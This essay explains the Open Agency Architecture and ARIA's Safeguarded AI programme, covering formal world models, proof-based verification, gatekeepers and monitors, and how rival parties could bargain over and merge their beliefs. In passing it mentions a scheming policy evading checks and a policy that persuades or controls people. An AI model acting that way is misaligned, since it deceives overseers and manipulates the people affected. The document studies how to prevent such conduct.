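# Jointly Negotiated World Models and Specifications in the Open Agency Architecture

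## The Open Agency Architecture and the order of its steps

The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) is a plan for building very powerful AI and deploying it only under mathematical guarantees. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes online as davidad, introduced it in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a post on a forum for AI safety research. Under the plan, people first write an explicit mathematical model of the part of the world that the AI will act on. They then state, in the language of that model, what must and must not happen. They train an AI inside the model only after these two steps, and they deploy it only if a computer can prove that it meets the requirements. Dalrymple also wants parties with different goals to write the requirements together, and his roadmap ends in an international consortium.

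The OAA is Dalrymple's answer to the question of what AI system would help to end the acute risk period ethically, without creating catastrophic risks worse than the status quo. The acute risk period is the years in which somebody could build an AI that does irreversible harm to humanity and nothing would dependably prevent it. Dalrymple presents the OAA as a stopgap for this period. He concedes that a system people would happily defer to forever needs deeper theory, and he expects AI to arrive before that theory does. His follow-up post, *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), has the same modest aim of specifying the absence of a catastrophe, perhaps adding a handful of bounded tasks such as supplying clean water, and using the time gained.

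### What came from Drexler

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), an explanation that Dalrymple proofread, credits the Oxford researcher Eric Drexler with the name and many of the high-level ideas. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) contrasts two pictures of advanced AI. In the older one, a single agent has its own goals, makes plans that may be unreadable to anyone else and carries them out itself, and humans may get one chance to set the goals. In an open agency, people supply the goals as prompts. Several models propose plans, others criticise and compare them, and separate agents with deadlines and budgets do the work under independent monitoring. Kolly and Segerie compare this to an "agency" in the sense of an international organisation.

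Drexler's text came out a little after Dalrymple's post, so Dalrymple must have drawn on earlier work and conversation. In the questions and answers under the 2022 post, he already cites Drexler's arguments that good design can make collusion between AI systems very unlikely. Drexler also clarifies that the model describes roles, and that one very capable system could in principle fill all of them.

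Dalrymple kept Drexler's separation of roles but replaced his reliance on diversity among imperfect systems with a central formal model of the world and proofs about it. Diversity makes failures less catastrophic but doesn't rule them out.

### From model to deployment

Suppose two neighbouring countries, one with hydroelectric dams and the other with wind farms, share an electricity grid and want an AI to keep supply equal to demand. The example is invented, but *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, lists grid balancing among the possible early demonstrations.

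The first step is to build the model. AI services that Dalrymple calls modellers draft descriptions of the lines, turbines, reservoirs, weather and demand, and humans review the drafts much as programmers review each other's code. A version-control system tracks every edit, who has approved it, and which disagreements reviewers have agreed to leave unresolved. Some modellers look for sequences of events that the model allows but that would astonish an expert, since these usually point to a mistake in the model.

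Stripped of the engineering, a world model consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a set O of observations, and two rules:

observe: S → O

step: S × A → C(S)

The first rule specifies what the controller can observe in each state, such as meter readings but not a hidden crack in a transformer. The second, the transition rule, takes a state and an action and returns a credal set, which is a closed and convex set of probability distributions over the next states. "Convex" means that any blend of two distributions in the set is also in the set. An ordinary probabilistic model would return a single distribution. Dalrymple calls models with credal sets "infra-Bayesian", after a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, though he says he mostly just means credal sets.

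The sets are there because some uncertainty is hard to express as a single number. Engineers know fairly well how often a transformer fails, but they can only guess how often a new kind of cyberattack succeeds. A single made-up probability would hide how uncertain that guess is, while a range shows it in the model. Kolly and Segerie add that this helps with known unknowns but not with possibilities that no one has thought of.

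The next step is to specify the desiderata. A desideratum is a function that scores a trajectory, which is a finite sequence of states and actions, such as one possible history of the grid over a winter. In the 2022 post, zero is by convention the good score for safety, so one desideratum might count the hours in which any hospital lost power, and another might measure how far the reservoirs fell below what farmers downstream need. AI services called elicitors help people express such wishes in the model's language. Some of them also search for trajectories that satisfy every desideratum so far but that people would still hate, such as a winter in which the controller prevented blackouts by cutting off the factories in November.

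The next step is to train a policy, which takes the whole history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. The policy learns by trial and error inside the model, as DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero does, with a reward that combines the desiderata. Different weightings of the desiderata produce different policies, such as one that spares the dams or one that wastes less wind. The simulator is deliberately pessimistic, so it searches everything the model permits for ways the current policy could go wrong and feeds them back into training.

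A good record in simulation is still only a record. The next step is model checking, in which a program establishes what a policy can do across all the behaviour that the model allows, including the cases that no simulation happened to visit. The result is a proved probability bound. For a policy π and a bad event B, it has the form:

for every distribution P that the model allows under π, P(B) ≤ ε

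In Dalrymple's slightly more general 2024 version, if some condition holds at one time, the probability of a second condition at a later time lies within a stated range.

Suppose the weather services agree only that the wind fails on a January evening with a probability between 2% and 5%, and the two countries accept a blackout risk of at most 0.2% per evening. One policy holds back a little water and leads to a blackout on 6% of the evenings when the wind fails. Its overall risk is between 0.12% and 0.3%, so it fails the check, even though it would pass if the true probability of wind failure were 2%. A policy with a larger reserve leads to a blackout on 2% of those evenings, so its risk is between 0.04% and 0.1% and it passes. The check works for both policies without anyone having to settle the exact probability of wind failure.

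Finding proofs of this kind for a large neural network is hard, so Dalrymple would give the search to powerful AI. Nobody needs to trust this AI, because it must produce a proof certificate that a small, simple program can check. He also favours search methods such as branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and discards those it can already bound. Good guesses speed up such a method, while bad guesses slow it down but can't make it accept a false result.

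A reader who restated the plan in a comment under the 2022 post pointed out that the credal sets must be wide enough that a scheming policy fails in at least one of the permitted worlds, but narrow enough that some useful policy succeeds in all of them. The reader thought the plan depended heavily on this delicate balance, and that if the idea is sound, a small toy example ought to show it. Dalrymple apparently agreed and had such a demonstration on a to-do list. The reader noted that any AI able to find a policy that meets these conditions would also put pressure on every weak spot in the theorem.

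Several policies may pass, so a bargaining solver chooses among them. The stakeholders then review the choice and decide whether to deploy it. Kolly and Segerie also place older safety methods at this point, such as trying to break the system or to read its internal workings. Dalrymple expects at least one stakeholder to ask for some of these methods even when they have a proof.

The deployed policy works at a high level, handing out small jobs to narrower AI systems, each with its own goal and deadline. A narrow system's reward turns negative if it runs past its deadline. How long the top-level policy should run is unsettled. Kolly and Segerie give a week as an example, with a minute for the narrow systems, while Dalrymple suggested that the founding coalition might choose some number of decades. A shared grid controller that lapses every week, unlike one that runs for thirty years, gives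 both countries a regular chance to walk away or rewrite the model.

### Why the model comes before the training

Developers usually work in the opposite order, training a large network and then examining it. Dalrymple sees weaknesses in the ways they examine it. A test with a fixed set of questions can reveal a problem, but a clean result gives little confidence about questions outside the set, and users can build a model into larger programs that no tester foresaw. Expert attackers are more inventive than a fixed test, but they are few and slow, and cannot try everything. In the 2022 discussion, he says the weakness of reading the network's internals is that a useful network will always be larger than anyone's understanding of it.

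His positive argument is nearly a matter of logic. A proof of safety needs a specification to prove. Some specifications concern only the network's inputs and outputs, for instance that a tiny change in a meter reading never flips the decision. But "no hospital loses power" concerns things outside the network, so stating it formally requires a model that already includes hospitals, power lines, and a rule for how a decision at the control desk affects them. The model must therefore come before the specification, and the specification before the proof. Training also comes after the model and the specification, because the network has to learn to perform well against that specification, and should preferably be one that a checker can handle.

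The order also determines what humans have to understand. Dalrymple thinks people can fully understand a world model if AI helps to write it and they discard the parts they cannot follow. He does not think they can do the same for policies. The rules of Go, for example, fit on a page, but no human can fully understand the best policies for playing it. A model checker can still verify such a policy because it works on the entire network, and what it proves holds whether or not anyone can explain why. A policy fails the check if it shows a dangerous behaviour that the specification excludes, whether that behaviour came from deception or from clumsy training.

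All of this depends on the model being accurate. A proof about the grid applies only to the grid as modelled, so if the modellers forgot that the two control rooms share a telephone exchange, the power can still fail even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple had once made this objection to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's idea of provably beneficial AI. He came to think that good enough models are plausible, though probably only with credal sets. The 2024 thesis adds monitors as a second safeguard, which compare incoming data with the model while the system runs. It also relaxes the order of the steps by having developers adapt an existing general-purpose AI, so much of the training takes place before anyone works with the world model.

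### The four assumptions

Dalrymple listed the hypotheses that must hold for the plan to work. One of them, the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, is that people can build a purely descriptive world model that covers enough of the important dynamics, accurately enough, to end the acute risk period, and that some group of humans understands as well as humans understand existing science. He called this speculative because MuZero's internal model is not designed to be readable. According to Kolly and Segerie, the model needs no physics deeper than quantum chemistry, and Dalrymple expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. They also report Kosoy's claim that only three people in the world fully understood the infra-Bayesian theory, which is a difficulty for a model that many experts have to check.

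Deontic Sufficiency, which concerns the goals, holds that there is a list of features of trajectories that people can understand, and that keeping all of them near zero is achievable and would make human survival very likely. The hope is that this doesn't require much ethics. Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's comparison with hearing, in which one need not understand music to know that ears are safe below 80 decibels. Dalrymple would write most of the list as boundaries that the AI must not cross, such as one around a human body. This could cover deaths from violence or pandemics but probably not from cancer, which happens inside the boundary.

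The third assumption, Model-Checking Feasibility, is that developers will be able to train policies whose performance a formally verified checker can bound with high confidence. It also requires that the method arrive soon enough that switching to it would leave every member of a coalition better off, and that the coalition be large enough to carry out the plan. This second requirement is political, and two hostile states could fail to meet it even if they accepted every theorem.

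The Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis is the one Dalrymple felt "pretty confident" about. The thesis is that training can put a time limit on a task so that even a very capable system avoids lock-in, meaning it does not fix the world's course beyond that limit. Kolly and Segerie quote him as saying that the technique provides a shutdown timer rather than an off switch, so it cannot be used to stop the system early.

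He added that if any of the four is false, the failure would show before deployment, so the attempt would end as "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is most plausible for model checking, where failure means that the checker finds no proof. It is less plausible for the world model, because a gap that reviewers miss gives no warning, and the resulting proof is valid only for the inaccurate model.

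### From OAA to Safeguarded AI

The plan became a funded programme in mid-2024, a few months after ARIA published the thesis for it in February. Dalrymple's thesis centres on a "gatekeeper", an AI meant to understand the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. It retains the OAA's models, specifications, certificates and stakeholders, but on a much smaller scale. The programme set out to demonstrate the method in at least one narrow domain, with the defence of humanity against rogue AI as an eventual application. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues placed the approach in a wider family and argued that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe.

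The programme has since moved further from the original. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected, so a dedicated team to build the machine-learning parts was no longer worth the money. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in *Safeguarded AI* (the second version of the thesis, May 2026) that ARIA redirected the £18 million meant for that work to verification tools. This change dates from late 2025, when Dalrymple was still director. Ammann also judged that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a total budget of £59 million, cybersecurity as the first field of application, and Dalrymple as technical advisor.

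Dalrymple had dropped the old name well before that. He was already writing "Safeguarded AI (formerly known as an Open Agency Architecture, or OAA)" in *A list of core AI safety problems*. In March 2024 he added a note to the top of the 2022 post, calling it an early draft that the Safeguarded AI thesis had made largely outdated, and stopped using "OAA" as a proper noun. He still considered Safeguarded AI an open agency architecture, in lower case.

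## What the plan's documents say about joint authorship, bargaining and approval

Although outdated, Dalrymple's 2022 post still has his fullest description of the tools that several parties would use together. He presented it as one possible way to divide the work, and warned that he was less confident about the finer details. Kolly and Segerie fill in some of the parts, and Dalrymple wrote much of their annex, including its answer on governance. None of these texts specifically discusses two hostile states, though Dalrymple did consider military rivalry. In *AI Neorealism* (December 2022), a post on what a successful plan must achieve, he lists among the routes to catastrophe a security dilemma in which armies with AI strike first because attack is easier than defence and their AI systems can't make credible promises to each other.

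### The tools that stakeholders share

The work starts with an agenda-setting system. In Dalrymple's 2022 post, it helps the parties' human representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. Kolly and Segerie describe a more practical tool that recommends what the modellers should add next, which requirement to formalise next, and which "pivotal process" to pursue. A pivotal process is a large intervention meant to end the acute risk period, and their examples are nanobots everywhere and a very persuasive chatbot. Rival governments would be unlikely to treat the choice of intervention as a technical matter, and whoever controls the agenda can keep a subject out of the negotiation. Neither text has a rule for settling disputes about the agenda.

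People then review the AI modellers' drafts of the world model. One reader objected that humans are bad at judging formal statements, even ones only a few hundred lines long. Dalrymple answered that at least three people have reviewed every one of Google's several billion lines of code. He added that AI assistants can help, but that reading their output does not replace understanding the formal text. The Google example shows that people can review formal text on a huge scale, but it is weaker evidence that rivals could do so together, because Google's reviewers share an employer and rarely gain from slipping an error past each other. Dalrymple also does not say who would build and run the modellers, and a government might reasonably refuse drafts from a system that its rival had trained.

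He specifies the version-control system more fully than any other tool for joint authorship. It records approvals, open disagreements, and where some stakeholders defer to others. The annex adds that each change should be small enough for a single expert in the field to understand fully, and that the system should allow forks (parallel versions of the same piece). In the example of the shared electricity grid, both countries' engineers might approve the description of the power lines. The country with the wind farms might defer to its neighbour's hydrologists on reservoir levels, and the two might keep separate versions of how fast demand will grow.

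Such records show everyone where the disagreements are, but Dalrymple doesn't say whether one party's disapproval keeps a piece out of the model, or whether a party can withdraw its deference after discovering that the other side's hydrologists were wrong.

A separate version-control system tracks the requirements that stakeholders write with the help of AI elicitors. Because these requirements refer to things in the world model, the system also needs a way to "rebase" them, or rewrite them to fit the new version, when the modellers change the model. Suppose the modellers replace one downstream farming region with three, one of which has its own wells. A rule that "the farming region" must never run short of water could now cover all three or only the two without wells, and the choice may affect a lot of water. A factual change to the model can therefore reopen a political settlement, and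 Dalrymple gives no party the right to approve or refuse a rebase.

A reader of *A list of core AI safety problems* asked Dalrymple how the plan would cope with AI that argues people into bad values. He replied that all arguments about what ought to happen belong to the drafting of the specification, where the AI assistants should be no smarter than humans. The more powerful system that comes later may argue only that its plan meets the specification. This protects the parties from superhuman persuasion, but a human-level assistant could still favour its builder's interests.

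After training, the bargaining solver calculates what each policy would be worth to each stakeholder and selects a Pareto-optimal one. If the solution requires a random draw, Dalrymple would take the numbers from a verifiable source such as drand, a public service that several organisations run jointly so that none of them can rig the result. This is one of the few places where he specifies a defence against a party that cheats.

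The stakeholders then receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it, and decide together whether to deploy. Dalrymple suggests a weighted majority vote, or some other procedure that a weighted majority prefers. That could work in a consortium of twenty members. With two members, the one with more weight decides alone, or each has a veto if their weights are equal. A hostile state would presumably insist on equal weights, or on enough other members to stop its rival from outvoting it. In a larger group, it would also worry that a majority could replace a voting rule that protects the minority.

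### One model or several

The plan allows parties to submit different world models, so two states could disagree about the facts and still use the procedure. In the 2023 annex, Dalrymple writes that the architecture would collect independent goals "and even differing world-models" from the stakeholders, and then bargain over policies. He again proposes accepting differing models and specifications from all stakeholders in *A list of core AI safety problems*. The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis could suggest that every party must sign a single description of the world, because it refers to one world model that a group of humans fully understands.

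The 2022 post is compatible with this, since Dalrymple writes there that a model built from credal sets is "really a large class of world models". Kolly and Segerie also expect something closer to a collection of models, because many sciences have competing theories. "Fully understood" is a lower standard than it may seem, because the benchmark is existing science. No single person has mastered all of that science, and scientists still dispute parts of it.

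He seems to have come to give stakeholders a larger part. In a reply under the 2022 post, he agreed that people should first try the idea on much simpler worlds. Forecasters would model how actions lead to outcomes, and a broader group of stakeholders would specify only what each outcome is worth to them. In the annex, stakeholders may also bring their own facts. That is probably more realistic for rivals, who would otherwise have to agree on which experts are neutral.

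The definitions in Kolly and Segerie's annex show how little the parties would have to share. A policy works only from past observations and actions, and its definition doesn't mention the states of the world. Two parties could therefore evaluate the same policy π in models with different states and different transition rules, as long as both models use the same actions and observations. Each party i would then have its own score:

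uᵢ(π) = the value of π to party i, calculated in party i's model

The solver needs only these numbers. Suppose one country thinks the chance of a dry year is 10% to 20%, and its neighbour thinks it is 30% to 40%. Each can use its own range to score a policy that holds back water and one that doesn't.

Dalrymple doesn't say whose model a policy must pass in when the parties' models differ, even though a certificate holds only for the model it refers to. If a policy has to pass in every party's model, every party gets a guarantee it can believe, but any party can block all policies by submitting an absurdly pessimistic model. If it has to pass in only one, the other parties get a proof about a model they don't believe. The texts also don't settle whose model the policies would be trained in.

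The parties may not need to agree on how people will behave. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple wants the model to be deliberately vague about what people will decide and do. He would penalise an AI for moving the world away from the course it would have taken without powerful AI. If the model contained precise predictions of human behaviour, an AI could reduce the penalty by controlling people so that the predictions came true. Leaving people alone becomes the best way to keep the penalty low when the model allows a wide range of behaviour.

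This would help rival states, because the model could leave open each side's intentions, which are probably what they would find hardest to agree on. However, a wide range also includes hostile behaviour, so a policy would have to meet its requirements in that case too. Dalrymple also concedes that somebody could replace the vague part with a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language, and that the resulting policy would probably try to persuade people of things. Control over this part of the model is therefore a security matter. He proposes to address such misuse outside the model, through worldwide limits on computing power and monitoring to enforce them.

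The plan still requires agreement on what the system is for, even if models differ. In the same list, Dalrymple writes that countries must negotiate and agree on the objectives of a pivotal process, but that the plan doesn't require a world government.

### Who bargains, and with what weight

The political side has larger gaps. The table shows Dalrymple's answers in the 2022 post and the two 2023 texts. The last column comes from *TA1.4 Sociotechnical Integration*, a call for proposals that ARIA published in October 2024 as part of Safeguarded AI.

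| Question | December 2022 | April and August 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who are the parties? | Unnamed stakeholders and their human representatives | Companies, countries, engineers, governments, perhaps citizens' assemblies | "Diverse groups of stakeholders" |
| What are their weights? | A weighted vote, with no weights given | Dalrymple notes that somebody must settle who has high bargaining power | Open |
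| Which bargaining solution applies? | Any Pareto-optimal one | The Nash bargaining solution | A research question |
| What is the disagreement point? | Not given | The random dictator policy | Open |
| What happens if the vote fails? | Not given | Not given | Open |

The Nash bargaining solution is the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. The random dictator policy picks one stakeholder at random and does what that stakeholder wants. Dalrymple says in one sentence of *A list of core AI safety problems* that combining the two balances fairness and Pareto-optimality, but he gives no worked example. ARIA treated the matter as open again a year later, so the sentence is better read as his preference in 2023 than as a fixed part of the design.

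A reader objected in a comment on the post that this disagreement point gives malicious parties an advantage. If a small group wants the AI to hurt everyone else as much as possible, the others will concede a great deal to avoid the risk of that group winning the lottery. The reader was thinking of a few fanatics among billions of people. The problem could be worse between two hostile states, because each would have a 50% chance of winning an even lottery.

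The choice of parties also changes the lottery. If every citizen has a ticket, a populous country has far more tickets than a small neighbour, but if the parties are governments, each country has one. Dalrymple's text is compatible with either choice. He writes that a pivotal process should come as close as possible to a fair improvement for all citizens, but the practical reason he gives is that engineers and governments need to feel good about the work and cooperate without hiding their goals.

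The solver would also measure gains against the lottery, while the reports to the voters would compare the policy with the status quo. For a state that is comfortable today, a policy could be better than the lottery but worse than its current situation. The solver would then choose a policy that the voters reject.

Presumably the status quo then continues and the parties go back to negotiating, which suits anyone who gains from delay. Renewal is harder because a policy with a built-in time limit stops when the limit passes, whether or not the coalition has agreed on a successor. If the members are deadlocked when it expires, they lose whatever protection it provided, and the party that fears this more will have the weaker bargaining position.

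### A political bargain in place of alignment

Kolly and Segerie criticise Dalrymple's plan for leaving outer alignment, the task of giving an AI an objective that captures what people want, to a political bargain. They ask whether the stakeholders would be countries, religions, ethnicities, companies, generations or people from the future. They also ask who would represent each stakeholder, how much weight each would have, and how anyone would measure its gains and losses in each scenario. The system resulting from these negotiations would carry out a pivotal process, so a bad bargain could do enormous damage. Kolly and Segerie hope that most stakeholders would put human survival first and that the search for bad scenarios would expose harmful demands, but they aren't sure this would be enough.

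Dalrymple defends the plan on the grounds that its aim is modest. He explained under the 2022 post that the parties would look for a formal property that limits the worst outcomes and secures some minimum, such as everyone having the resources for at least their previous standard of living. He compares such properties to laws, which define what counts as bad in increasingly formal terms.

This answer is reasonable for some items on the list, since two hostile governments could plausibly agree that neither wants a pandemic. It works poorly for the pivotal process, which may change what each government can do to the other. A guarantee about living standards also doesn't cover military strength, which may matter more to a state that feels threatened.

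In the annex, Dalrymple presents the bargain as one of the plan's attractions. He concedes that it doesn't directly govern AI research, and that somebody would still have to say who gets a strong bargaining position. But he thinks decision-makers would find it easier to join a coalition if they had a good account of how the coalition would govern the result, and if that arrangement were better for everyone than the status quo. His argument depends on decision-makers believing that even the winner of a race faces a real chance of catastrophe, because a government that expects to win safely has much less reason to join. Dalrymple is more optimistic than some that many of them already believe this and that others will come to believe it.

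He also sees uses for the scheme before any large deployment. Early versions could help the parties decide how to allocate money, time and computing power for AI research, using a model only somewhat richer than the intuition that slowing down is good or bad. Governments could defend the scheme to the public as both fair and safe.

Dalrymple thought many companies and countries could each contribute a part of the plan, as in the Apollo programme or the International Space Station. The plan's components call for different AI techniques, and his guess was that the strengths in these techniques were spread across several laboratories. He thought a plan that relied on tuning a single system would end up more like the Manhattan Project. Of his two favourable examples, only the Space Station is much of a precedent for cooperation between rivals, since the United States undertook Apollo to compete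 with the Soviet Union. The argument has also weakened since 2023. In his ARIA interview of November 2025, Dalrymple expected frontier models to acquire many of the necessary capabilities soon by default, and a country that has such a model needs its partners' specialities less.

His fastest timetable put companies before states, with the laboratories committing themselves in late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028. An international consortium would follow by 2029, with planning starting in 2024. The companies' stage required a worked-out bargaining mechanism "a bit like the S-process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charitable fund, uses the S-process to combine several advisers' valuations of possible grants. The comparison gives some idea of how parties might report their preferences, but a charity's advisers have far less reason to mislead each other than hostile governments do.

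Dalrymple had written in *AI Neorealism* that once a strategy that met his standard became clear, he was optimistic about negotiations to adopt it, even if it was not fully competitive. Kolly and Segerie noted that this would require the major laboratories to agree to stop developing ever larger models for at least a year, and possibly longer. Someone who later reviewed their post doubted that this was politically feasible, even if everything else in the plan worked.

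### What ARIA kept

Much of this carried over into Safeguarded AI as Technical Area 1.4, "sociotechnical integration". In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple assigns it stakeholder deliberation about acceptable risks and specifications, the bargaining solutions, and the go/no-go decisions on any new deployment, release or publication. He regarded this work as a safeguard because, if the programme succeeds and developers learn to build AI that provably follows arbitrary specifications, the people it affects may have had too little say in those specifications.

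ARIA offered £3.4 million, about 6% of the programme's budget, to fund two to six teams for up to 18 months. It planned another £1 million for a later phase about the effects on society. ARIA funded six teams, with backgrounds in economics, law, policy, the social sciences and practical philosophy.

In its call, ARIA asked which voting methods or "quantitative bargaining solutions" could best handle "irreconcilable differences" in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances and preferences. It did not list differences in their world models, which Dalrymple had expressly accepted in 2023, though applicants could propose other topics.

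ARIA's examples of possible answers imply two quite different designs. In the first, researchers merge the parties' specifications before training. Each specification names states to reach and states to avoid, and the merged version gives every trajectory a single score. In the second, developers train policies for many combinations of the separate goals, then search for the policy that the bargaining rule selects. The second design is closer to the 2022 plan and probably suits rivals better, because they can see what each policy would do for them before they commit. With a merged score, they would have to settle their trade-offs in the abstract.

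The call also asked for ways to elicit "societal risk curves", which engineers use in fields such as nuclear energy and aviation. Each curve shows how often a society will tolerate accidents that kill at least a given number of people. For example, a country might accept an accident that kills at least ten people once every hundred years, but an accident that kills at least a thousand only once every million years. Two governments could compare their curves to see where they differ, and a model checker could use the agreed curve as a set of probability bounds.

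The institution ARIA had most clearly in mind was the organisation responsible for the programme's machine learning, which was much smaller than a coalition of states. ARIA wanted decision procedures that this organisation could write into its bylaws, and it invited the teams to stress-test the organisation's governance. The call mentions geopolitical structures only among the further topics that applicants might raise. According to the thesis, a diverse board would govern what the organisation published or released. ARIA called off the selection of that organisation in 2025, which left the procedures without their most obvious first user.

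### Which foreign partners ARIA sought

ARIA wanted the results of Technical Area 1.4 to be open to everyone, partly because it hoped the tools would one day support a global system for checking AI. But it limited who could take part, requiring most applicants to do more than half of the work in the United Kingdom and checking proposals for national security risks. It made exceptions to the location requirement for foreign projects that would make the programme more effective.

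Dalrymple's thesis lists joint workshops, extended research visits, joint working groups and information-sharing arrangements as ways for countries to cooperate. He hoped these would make systems compatible, spread safety-critical information and reduce the incentive to race. ARIA was exploring them "particularly with interested ATAS-exempt countries".

The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office runs the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). According to the British government's guidance, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, certain foreign students and researchers need a certificate before they can work in sensitive technological fields in the UK. *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* says the scheme is meant to keep knowledge out of foreign programmes for advanced conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction. For research, it covers mathematics, computer science,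 software engineering and artificial intelligence, and therefore the core of Safeguarded AI.

The rules exempt nationals of 38 countries: the 27 members of the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China, Russia and India are not on the list.

Dalrymple used Britain's list of countries whose researchers can skip a security check to indicate which partners the programme preferred. Most of them are British allies. The word "particularly" left ARIA free to talk to other countries. A Chinese mathematician can still apply for a certificate, and the scheme doesn't stop anyone abroad from downloading open-source tools. But the countries that most need to be part of an agreement were outside the group that ARIA mainly approached, so whatever such partnerships achieved would be weak evidence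 about cooperation between hostile states.

Ammann's 2026 thesis drops the section on international collaboration, in keeping with her doubts about an international consensus. It keeps the search for bargaining solutions but adds that the bargainers may have only partial or uncertain information about each other's preferences and attitudes to risk. Ammann also wants people outside the organisation that produced a proof to have good reason to trust it. Her examples are a regulator who accepts a company's safety case and a team that builds on another team's verified component.

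## Theory: combining two sides' beliefs in one model

Two states that disagree about the facts can still get a single safety guarantee that both believe, if they accept a more cautious policy. Dalrymple leaves open whose model to check a policy against when the parties' models differ, but the credal sets in his plan make it easy to use both. Hostile governments would probably never agree on the probability that one theory is right and not its competitor, but as Kolly and Segerie point out, people who work with such sets don't have to assign one.

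### One guarantee for two models

Call the two countries that share the electricity grid A and B. Each has a credal set with the probability distributions that its own experts consider possible under a given policy. To merge the two sets, the countries can take their convex hull, which is the smallest convex set that contains both:

hull = all blends λp + (1 − λ)q, with p from A's set, q from B's set and λ between 0 and 1

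Under such a blend, a bad event H has the probability λp(H) + (1 − λ)q(H). This number lies between p(H) and q(H), so a blend is never worse than the worse of its two ingredients. It follows that:

highest P(H) in the hull = the larger of A's highest P(H) and B's highest P(H)

A proof that P(H) stays below a limit across the whole hull therefore holds under both A's beliefs and B's. Conversely, for a limit of this kind, a policy that passes in both models separately also passes in the hull. The blends keep the merged set convex, so the same checker can work with it. Dalrymple regards convex sets as the canonical way to combine ordinary risk with uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability.

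Suppose both countries accept at most a 2% chance per winter that a hospital loses power, and they are considering two policies. The numbers are invented.

| Policy | Harm in A's model | Harm in B's model | Harm over the hull | Result at a 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5–1% | 1–4% | 0.5–4% | Fails |
| Q | 0.2–0.8% | 0.5–1.5% | 0.2–1.5% | Passes |

Under policy Q, the countries keep more water in reserve and so sell less electricity. If P would earn them €100 million a year and Q only €80 million, their disagreement costs them €20 million a year. A's experts will consider this a waste, since P is well within the limit in their model. Better evidence could be worth that €20 million a year, because the countries could use P if a joint study of the power lines brought B's upper estimate down from 4% to 2%.

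P fails regardless of A's estimates. For any single limit, the more pessimistic side alone determines whether a policy passes, so the hull doesn't stop a party from blocking policies by submitting an exaggerated model.

The true probability could also lie outside the hull. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion For Models With Distorted Beliefs*, use the same blends to judge financial markets, calling an outcome efficient only if it is efficient under every convex combination of the traders' beliefs. In slides from 2012, Brunnermeier and colleagues say this assumes that the objective probability lies somewhere between the traders' beliefs. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, doubt that assumption, because once we admit that each person may be wrong, we can hardly rule out that everyone is. If the engineers of both countries rely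 on the same outdated weather records, both could underestimate the risk of a windless January. They could add a safety margin beyond the hull, but they couldn't determine from their two models how large to make it.

### Disputes about single parts

The hull in this example keeps each country's model whole. In practice, the countries may share most of the model and have different versions of only some pieces. If ten pieces have two versions each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assemble a complete model. A believes in one of these combinations, B believes in another, and neither country believes in the remaining 1,022. But a policy that must be safe under any mixture of versions has to be safe in those too.

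Combining the two sides' beliefs component by component can rule out a policy that both sides' own models accept. Suppose a blackout happens only if a cable and a backup turbine fail on the same evening, and the two failures are independent. Country A puts the probability of failure at 10% for the cable and 1% for the turbine, and country B puts them at 1% and 10%. Both calculate a blackout risk of 0.1%. With A's figure for the cable and B's figure for the turbine, the risk is 1%. A policy with these risks meets a limit of 0.5% in both countries' models but exceeds it in a combination that neither country proposed.

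The same thing can happen over time. If the countries merge their credal sets separately at every step, the worst case can follow A's model on Monday and B's on Tuesday. They can prevent this by giving every state a label, "A" or "B", that never changes and that the controller can't observe. The merged model then contains both original models but doesn't allow switching between them.

But keeping the models whole isn't always right. A may well be right about the cable and B about the turbine, in which case the unpopular combination is true. A sensible compromise might be to tie together the pieces that depend on the same theory and let the others vary freely.

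### Merging beliefs and values

The countries also have to choose among the policies that pass, and that choice depends on their goals as well as their beliefs. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if everybody agrees on the probabilities and the group respects unanimous preferences, the group must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser (1979) and Philippe Mongin (1995) found that when beliefs differ, a group that averages its members' beliefs, averages their utilities, and uses those averages to maximise expected utility can't in general respect every unanimous preference unless it ignores some members, or in the extreme case all but one.

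Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, explain what goes wrong with the story of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so each expects to gain:

0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10

If the group gives both men equal weight, the duel has a total value of 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins, so no joint belief about who is the better shot can make it worth fighting. A duel could have positive value only if one man had more than five-sixths of the weight.

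Mongin (2016) called this "spurious unanimity". The two men agree on the duel only because their disagreement about who will win cancels out their disagreement about who should. Two hostile states could both favour a policy that lifts limits on military drones in a disputed strait, because each expects its own fleet to prevail. A bargaining solver that scored the policy for each state using that state's own model would report a gain for both.

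Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler conclude that the group should have to respect a unanimous preference only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of each option's outcomes. They prove that under this weaker condition, the group's beliefs are a weighted combination of the members' beliefs, and its utility is a weighted combination of their utilities. They argue that society shouldn't cite the men's agreement as a reason to endorse the duel, but they don't argue that society should forbid it.

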